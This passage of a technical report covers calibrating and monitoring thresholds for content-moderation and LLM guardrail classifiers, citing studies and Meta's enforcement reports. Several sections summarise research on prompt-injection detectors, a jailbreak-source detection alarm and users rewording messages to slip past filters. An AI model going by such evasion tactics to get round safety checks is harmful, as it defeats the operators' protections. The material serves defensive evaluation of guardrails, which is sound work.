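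Reviewer errors use up both budgets. At correlation 0, if reviewers get 5% of the band wrong in each direction, over-refusal rises to 1.4% and misses to 5.7%. The operator therefore has to measure reviewers' errors and set both thresholds with some margin.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, instead set a limit on the number of reviews and look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best result within it. In their simulations the gains shrank as reviews increased, and reviewing 20% of items gave an F1 of about 0.93. They assume that scores are calibrated and that reviewers make no mistakes.

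They show that if the aim is to get the most decisions right, reviewers should see the items closest to a 50% probability of harm. The band in the example is far lower because harm is rare and the miss budget is strict. At correlation 0, it runs from about 0.4% to about 7%.

The relative severity of errors can also move the band. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) ranks cases by how much a review is expected to reduce the loss from errors, after subtracting the cost of the review and the loss from the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a wrong block has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 20. If the system would allow a message with a 4% chance of being a threat, the expected loss is 0.8. If it would block a message with a 60% chance, the expected loss is 0.4. The reviewer's time is better spent on the 4% message, although the 60% message looks far more uncertain.

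A symmetric band around a low threshold can easily become too wide. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a threshold at 0.15. A margin of 0.05 sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the next stage, but a margin of 0.15 sends scores from 0 to 0.30, which covers nearly all scores in most traffic.

Fixed bands also don't adjust to the length of the review queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. That is roughly 133,000 posts a day per reviewer. At 1,500 posts per shift, a reviewer could check about 1% of them. Arrivals and staffing both fluctuate, so a band that suits an average day sends reviewers more posts than they can check on a busy day and leaves them idle on a quiet one. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review only if the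 expected harm from an automatic decision outweighs the delay the review would add. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

Some posts that need human judgement never enter the band, because the classifier is confident about them. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can even be more confident about the posts people disagree on most, so a band based on confidence may keep reviewers from seeing satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. Reviewing a small random sample from outside the band would at least reveal this.

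A stronger model can do the review instead of a person, which suits a chat service that can't wait for human review. Na's ResponseGuard made errors on 5.5% of cases instead of 17.2% when it sent the half it was least sure about to a stronger model. But the results can also be poor. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), each backed by a large language model. To miss at most 1% of attacks, the systems had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewing model, and they still blocked over 40% of benign inputs.

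Much of the problem comes from the reviewer. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid misses almost regardless of false alarms, and it flagged 98.6% of benign inputs in the calibration data. Rescaling the detectors' scores didn't change the number of escalations. Attacks also made up 88% of the test inputs, so the 91.8% is a poor guide to the load in ordinary traffic.

### Thresholds for prompts and responses together

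A service that filters both prompts and responses has twenty thresholds, and a benign exchange gets through only if it passes all of them. If the 1% budget covers the whole exchange, each filter gets 0.5% and each category 0.05%. In the example classifier, a filter then catches 76% of violations, compared with 82% when it gets the full 1%.

Whether the second filter makes up for this depends on how often the two filters miss the same exchanges. When both the prompt and the response are harmful, the pair catches 94% of exchanges if the filters' misses are independent, 85% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 76% if they always coincide. Above a correlation of about 0.7, one filter with the full budget does better than the pair. When only the response is harmful, as in the tiger example, the prompt filter adds nothing and still uses half the budget.

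Operators can recover some of the loss by fitting the thresholds to the two filters' combined flags, since an innocent question about poisons may well trigger both. The calibration data should then consist of whole exchanges. The response filter only receives responses to prompts that the prompt filter allowed, so changing the prompt thresholds changes the traffic to which the response thresholds apply.

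Adding up results from separate tests can underestimate over-refusal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards, and the assembled system refused 83% of a set of benign prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The safeguards interacted because some of them changed the prompt or the model's behaviour instead of just blocking. The over-refusal budget therefore has to apply to a test of the complete system.

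A tiered design uses the second check only on uncertain cases. *Exstill* (2026) describes this pattern in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, where a fast topic classifier runs first and a reasoning model then decides whether to show the user the response.

### Comparing designs at the same refusal rate

A tiered design can look better than a single threshold only because it was tuned to a different balance between catching harmful prompts and blocking safe ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari checked for this in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (November 2026). Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes/no question a developer writes. They tested it as a guardrail for a small Qwen model, using 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous.

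The single gate blocked prompts scoring 0.5 or more. The tiered gate blocked at 0.9, allowed anything below 0.3, and in between let the model answer and had Jev judge the answer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari then retuned both designs to refuse the same share of safe prompts:

| Design | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Responses reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate, original threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
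| Tiered gate, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single gate, retuned to 4% refusals | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Tiered gate, retuned to 4% refusals | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Single gate, retuned to 10% refusals | 2.4% | 10.0% | none |
| Tiered gate, retuned to 10% refusals | 2.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

With its original thresholds, the tiered gate was worse than a single gate retuned to the same refusal rate. After its own thresholds were retuned, it was slightly better, catching about five more of the 720 harmful prompts at the 4% budget and about two more at the 10% budget.

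Even that advantage may come from tuning and testing on the same prompts. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts with a 10% refusal cap, both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts in the other 40% and refused 14% of the safe ones. The best tiered setting didn't review any responses. The refusals above the cap could be due to chance, since the test portion had only 100 safe prompts and a true rate of 10% would give 14 or more refusals about one time in eight. Even the full set of 250 safe prompts is too small to establish much about refusal rates.

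The study also used only one guard, one small model and a single harm score, so it doesn't test separate category thresholds. It counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure, but in a manual check of 40 such answers, six were harmless. In its original setting, the response check stopped almost as many answers to safe prompts (six) as to harmful ones (seven). In traffic with 1% violating messages, nearly all the answers it stopped would probably be to safe prompts.

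### Giving each stage its own share of the budget

An operator of a multi-stage system also wants to know which stage causes the errors. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides one error budget among the stages. The paper studies question answering, where a cheap model answers if it is confident and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive one.

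Each stage's errors count as a share of all questions, not just those it answers. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the system's error rate. At most one stage answers each question, so the contributions add up to the total.

A moderation system might use a fast filter that permanently clears low-scoring exchanges and a stronger one that decides the rest. Every miss then comes from exactly one stage, so a 5% miss budget can be split into 3% for the fast filter and 2% for the stronger one. After fixing the thresholds, the operator runs the whole system on a separate set of n fresh violating exchanges for each stage and counts the number m that the stage wrongly clears. As in ordinary conformal risk control, the stage passes if (m + 1) / (n + 1) is within its budget. With 999 exchanges per set, the fast filter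 may wrongly clear up to 29 and the stronger one up to 19. A 2% budget requires at least 49 exchanges, even with no errors. The stages' errors can be correlated in any way, because averages add regardless of correlation. If harm gets through only when both filters fail, misses can't be divided between the stages this way, but wrong blocks can, as in MultiRisk.

The experiments are a weak test of how useful this is. Sun and colleagues report results mainly for a budget of 45%, far looser than any moderation budget, and the strictest budgets that passed were between 30% and 40%. Their method's error rate was 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points lower than that of a single overall check, a difference of four to six questions out of 300. On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade.

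The guarantee also leaves out cases that no stage accepts, and it counts no errors if the system fails its check and switches to a fallback. A moderation system would therefore need a fallback that blocks items or sends them to review, because harmful items that the fallback allowed would not count against any budget.

### From the budget to the method

Which method to use depends on what the operator has promised to limit. The data needs below are for the example service, and most are minimums.

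| Budget | Method | Labelled data | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated cost for each kind of error | Separate threshold per category, from the cost ratio | Enough items in each category to calibrate its scores | Harm stays as common as it was |
| Over-refusal of 1%, overlap unknown or likely to change | Bonferroni | 999 benign items, preferably 9,999 | The benign items resemble live traffic |
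| Over-refusal of 1%, with stable overlap | Cutoff fitted to the joint flags, such as max-rank with split data | About 10,000 benign items for the ranks and 1,000 for the cutoff | False flags keep overlapping as before |
| Misses of 5% overall | Conformal risk control | 19 violating items, preferably 1,000 | The mix of harms stays the same |
| Misses of 5% in every category | Conformal risk control for each category | 19 violating items per category, or 104 for 95% confidence in all ten | The examples are independent, not near-copies |
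| At most 10% of blocks wrong in a batch | Benjamini–Hochberg | About 1,600 benign items | No benign surge scores unlike the calibration items |
| Misses and over-refusal together | Learn then Test | About 1,000 violating and 10,000 benign items, plus others for the search | The classifier is good enough for both budgets |
| Both budgets, but no setting passes | Review band | The same, plus a sample of rechecked reviews | Reviewers are accurate and keep up |
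| One budget across several stages | Compositional risk control | At least 1/(stage budget) − 1 items per stage | The fallback is safe |

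## Checking and updating thresholds after deployment

Whichever method an operator chooses, its thresholds fit the traffic, policy and classifier of one period. All of these can change after launch, and each change needs a different repair:

| What changes | Effect on errors | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes rarer | A larger share of blocks is wrong | Audits of blocked items | Reset any limit on wrong blocks |
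| A harmless topic that resembles harm becomes popular | Over-refusal rises | One category's flags jump | Collect new benign items |
| The policy | Old labels count the wrong errors | Reviewers disagree with old labels | Relabel the calibration items |
| The classifier version | Any error rate can move | Scores change on a fixed set of items | Rescore the calibration items |
| Users adapt to the filter | Misses rise | Audits of allowed items find more harm | Collect new violating items |
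| The overlap between categories | Combined error rates move | Flags per blocked item change | Refit the thresholds together |

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that custom policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". Its sample output identifies the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that could stay the same after an upgrade. A developer can detect a change in the model by scoring the same few hundred items every day and comparing the results. The existing labels are still valid, so recalibrating takes computing time but little human work.

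A policy change alters which flags are correct without changing any scores. If the operator decides to allow frank discussion of eating disorders, some self-harm flags that were correct under the old policy become over-refusals at the same thresholds.

People who want to get past a filter may reword their messages until the system allows them. The number of blocked messages then falls, which can look like an improvement. The old calibration items can't reveal the problem, because they don't contain the new wording.

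Changes in how the categories correlate are the hardest to notice. In the earlier example, over-refusal rose from 1% to 3.5% when the correlation between false flags fell from 0.8 to 0. Each category still flagged 0.36% of benign messages, so ten separate charts would have looked normal. But the average number of flags on a wrongly blocked message would have dropped from 3.6 to almost 1. Misses can be just as hard to notice when they rise because two categories start to fail on the same messages.

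### Alarms that need no labels

Some monitoring can run without human labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends running two tests together. A chi-squared test compares the current mix of the model's decisions with the mix at calibration. A CUSUM test adds up small deviations over time, so slow drift eventually triggers an alarm too.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes an add-on that estimates whether a safety classifier's decisions are correct under the operator's own policy. A change in those estimates signals drift. In one study, the add-on detected all ten attack campaigns, each of which used a kind of harm it had not been trained on. Updating the add-on repaired most episodes of drift without retraining the classifier.

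*Beyond Aggregate Risk* suggests deciding when to recalibrate by measuring the total variation distance between old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. To protect a miss budget, an operator has to measure this distance on violating messages alone, because their miss rate then can't rise by more than the distance. If the miss rate was 4% at calibration and the budget is 5%, a distance of up to 0.01 can't push the rate over budget. A distance of 0.01 over all traffic gives no such protection, because if 1% of messages are violating, all of them could be of a new kind. In the paper's tests on AI agents, violations under frozen thresholds grew with the distance, while continual recalibration kept the worst rate between 0.1% and 0.5%.

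These alarms all depend on what a model can detect. If the classifier scores a new coded insult like an ordinary joke, its scores and flags may hardly change, and only people reading a sample of the traffic would find the insult.

### Auditing blocked and allowed items

A random sample of blocked items shows what share of blocks is wrong. If reviewers find w wrong blocks among n, the estimate is p = w/n, with a 95% margin of roughly

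1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 36 of 400 sampled blocks are wrong, the estimated share of wrong blocks is 9%, give or take 2.8 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take a sample of about 3,150. If the invented service blocked 10,000 messages a day, 9% would mean 900 wrong blocks and an over-refusal rate of 0.09% (range 0.06% to 0.12%).

The same 400 items may provide very little information about a rare category. If only eight of them carry a self-harm flag and one of those flags is wrong, the true share of wrong self-harm flags could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. The operator should therefore sample each category's flags separately, as Meta does when it counts its mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so the overall rate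 mostly reflects spam.

Measuring misses requires a sample of allowed items, with extra items from just below the thresholds and the same weighting as for calibration data. Suppose the service allows 980,000 messages a day and labels 3,000 of them, about two review shifts:

| Allowed messages | Number a day | Labelled | Violating messages found | Estimated violating messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
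| Just below a threshold | 30,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 600 |
| All others | 950,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

If the service also blocks 9,000 violating messages a day, the estimated miss rate is 600 of 9,600, or 6.3%. But finding no violations in a sample of 1,500 messages from the second, low-scoring group only shows, with 95% confidence, that the group's violation rate is at most 0.2%. The group could still contain 1,900 violating messages a day, which would put the miss rate at 22%. If a week of such audits found none there, the upper limit would fall to about 270 messages a day, for a miss rate of 8.8%. Sampling more heavily near the threshold helps, but most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring messages.

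### Why appeals and user reports are biased

Appeals and reports cost less than audits, but neither is a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong. If 20% of the people wrongly blocked appeal, and 2% of those rightly blocked do, there are 38 appeals and 20 of them succeed. The appeal success rate is then 53%, and reversals make up 2% of all blocks, while the true error rate is 10%. Hiding the appeal button would reduce reversals but not wrongful blocks.

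Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrong removals increased, but it can't show by how much, because some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others.

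User reports depend on someone seeing the content and objecting to it. A person who asked a chatbot for harmful instructions and got them has no reason to report them. Organised groups can also report harmless posts they dislike. Sudden changes in appeals or reports are still worth investigating, since they may reveal a problem before the next audit does.

### What happened after Meta raised its thresholds

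Meta has published more than most companies about the effects of changing thresholds. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one to two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta's filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. Meta would usually wait for a user to report lesser violations before acting. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the changes meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

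Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. It reported half as many mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

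These reports also track prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. Meta described prevalence as mostly stable, with these exceptions:

| Period | Category and platform | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Bullying, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | A spike in violating posts in March |
| Q1 2025 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | More violating posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
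| Q2 2025 | Graphic violence, Facebook | Increase | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | Apparent increase | Better measurement |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and graphic violence on both; bullying, Facebook | Increase | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed the labels |
| Q4 2025 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
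| Q4 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | New reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Graphic violence, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

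Across the reports, the measured prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. Meta attributed part of the early increase to its effort to reduce mistakes, and one would expect higher thresholds to cause such an increase.

But the figures can't show how much of any change the thresholds caused. Meta changed its thresholds, its scope, its reviewers' training and its detection models within 18 months, and world events changed what people posted. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in the reports after March 2026. No comparison group kept the old thresholds. SMEX, a digital-rights group, points out that the January 2025 changes affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. A post that no longer breaks the rules stops counting towards prevalence, even if just as many people see it.

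The gain in precision is also hard to interpret. The December 2024 estimate and the later figures may not cover the same removals, since Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a measure that includes most enforcement actions but not yet all. Narrower enforcement can also raise overall precision just by changing the mix of removals. If 95% of removals in severe categories and 80% in less severe ones are correct, overall precision is 87.5% when the two groups are the same size. It rises to 92% when there are four severe removals for every less severe one, although precision has not improved in either group.

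Meta's sampling method is broadly sound. Reviewers label a sample of removed items, sometimes with two people labeling the same item and a third settling disagreements, and the method produces a 95% range. But the headline figures of 91% and 92% don't include that range or a breakdown by category.

### Thresholds that update themselves

An operator can also let each newly labelled item adjust the thresholds. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) does this with a one-line formula:

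α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the error budget, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the system made an error on item t and 0 otherwise. The system uses α_t, the working budget, to set its next threshold. Suppose the items are violating messages, the budget is 5% and γ is 0.01. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0095, which makes the filter stricter, and each catch raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every 19 catches, a miss rate of 5%.

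The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When α_t falls below 0, the system flags everything, so it makes no misses and α_t rises again. When α_t goes above 1, the system flags nothing, and the next miss brings it down. It therefore never moves more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1, and after T violating messages

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

If α_1 is 5%, the miss rate is within 9.6 percentage points of the budget after 1,000 violating messages and within about one point after 10,000.

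This holds for any sequence of messages, even without the exchangeability that the original conformal guarantees assume. As *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains, it's enough that the system becomes stricter or looser as α_t changes. But the guarantee covers only the average over time. A filter could miss nothing for 19 weeks and everything in the twentieth, and still average a 5% miss rate. Like any overall budget, the average can also hide misses in a rare category, unless that category has its own update and enough labels for it.

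The need for labels is the main obstacle. If the service labels 3,000 random messages a day, about 30 of them are violating, so collecting 10,000 violating messages takes eleven months. Labelling only flagged messages would be faster, but reviewers would never see a miss, so err_t would always be 0 and the thresholds would keep rising until the system flagged almost nothing.

Most methods for this kind of changing data assume that the true label arrives at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). A newer method, in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), works when each label arrives only with a fixed probability, which fits a random audit much better.

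*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that late labels can also make the updates overshoot, because the system makes several decisions before it sees the effect of an earlier change. If labels for 100 misses from one campaign arrived together and each counted as a full step, α_t would fall by 0.95 and the filter would block everything. The paper instead averages labels that arrive together into one update, which here would lower α_t by only 0.0095. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of undecided cases, and plans which ones to follow and for how long.

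Automatic updates also give users some influence over the thresholds. If the labels come from user reports, a group could make the filter stricter by reporting harmless posts as harmful ones it missed. Labels from random audits are much harder to manipulate, and a daily cap on how far a threshold can move would limit the damage from bad labels.

### An alarm for unfamiliar attacks

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for jailbreaks that come from a new attack method. The alarm needs no labels while it runs. For each prompt, it uses the chatbot's internal representation to compute a conformal p-value against every known attack method. A small p-value means the prompt would be unusual for that method.

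The system then converts each p-value p to −log p, so that stronger evidence gives a larger number, and averages these values over the last ten prompts. It takes the lowest average across the known methods and raises an alarm if this exceeds a cutoff three times in a row. When attackers switch from one known method to another, recent prompts soon fit the new method and its average is low, so the switch rarely causes an alarm.

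The team tested eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unseen. Streams of 1,000 prompts switched to the unseen method halfway through. The alarm detected 45.8% of these switches, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

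In a replay of recorded attacks, adding either version to an existing guardrail stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally worked. It also sent an extra 8% to 16% of prompts in the replayed streams for stricter review. The result assumes that this review always prevents the harmful response.

These streams contained only attacks, but on a real service attacks are scattered among ordinary messages. An operator would therefore probably have to run the alarm on prompts that another filter has already flagged as suspicious. Setting a new threshold after an alarm still requires labelled examples of the new attack.

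### What to record and what the law requires

Later checks are only possible if the operator records how it set each threshold. An invented record for one category might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most 5% of threats missed |
| Versions | Policy of August 1, classifier 3.2 |
| Calibration data | 181 threats, sampled September 1–28 |
| Threshold | 0.22 |
| Result | 4 missed (2.2%), 95% upper limit 5.0% |
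| All ten categories together | 83 of 10,000 benign items blocked (0.83%), 95% upper limit 1.0% |
| Next check | October 28, or at the next classifier update |

The upper limits matter more than the estimates because they show whether the data supports the claim. An operator can publish everything here except the thresholds, because publishing those could help people stay just below them. Auditors should still see the thresholds.

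In the European Union, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" and any safeguards. Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or define accuracy.

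The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Very large platforms must report every six months and break the figures down by official EU language. All reports must stay public for at least five years. The instructions for these figures don't require confidence limits, thresholds or a breakdown by kind of harm.

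Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. Eight large platforms reported overall figures, including these:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
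| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare. On the invented service, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and have a recall of zero. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its automated systems miss almost all violating content, but the gap between platforms is so large that they probably don't measure recall the same way. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country.
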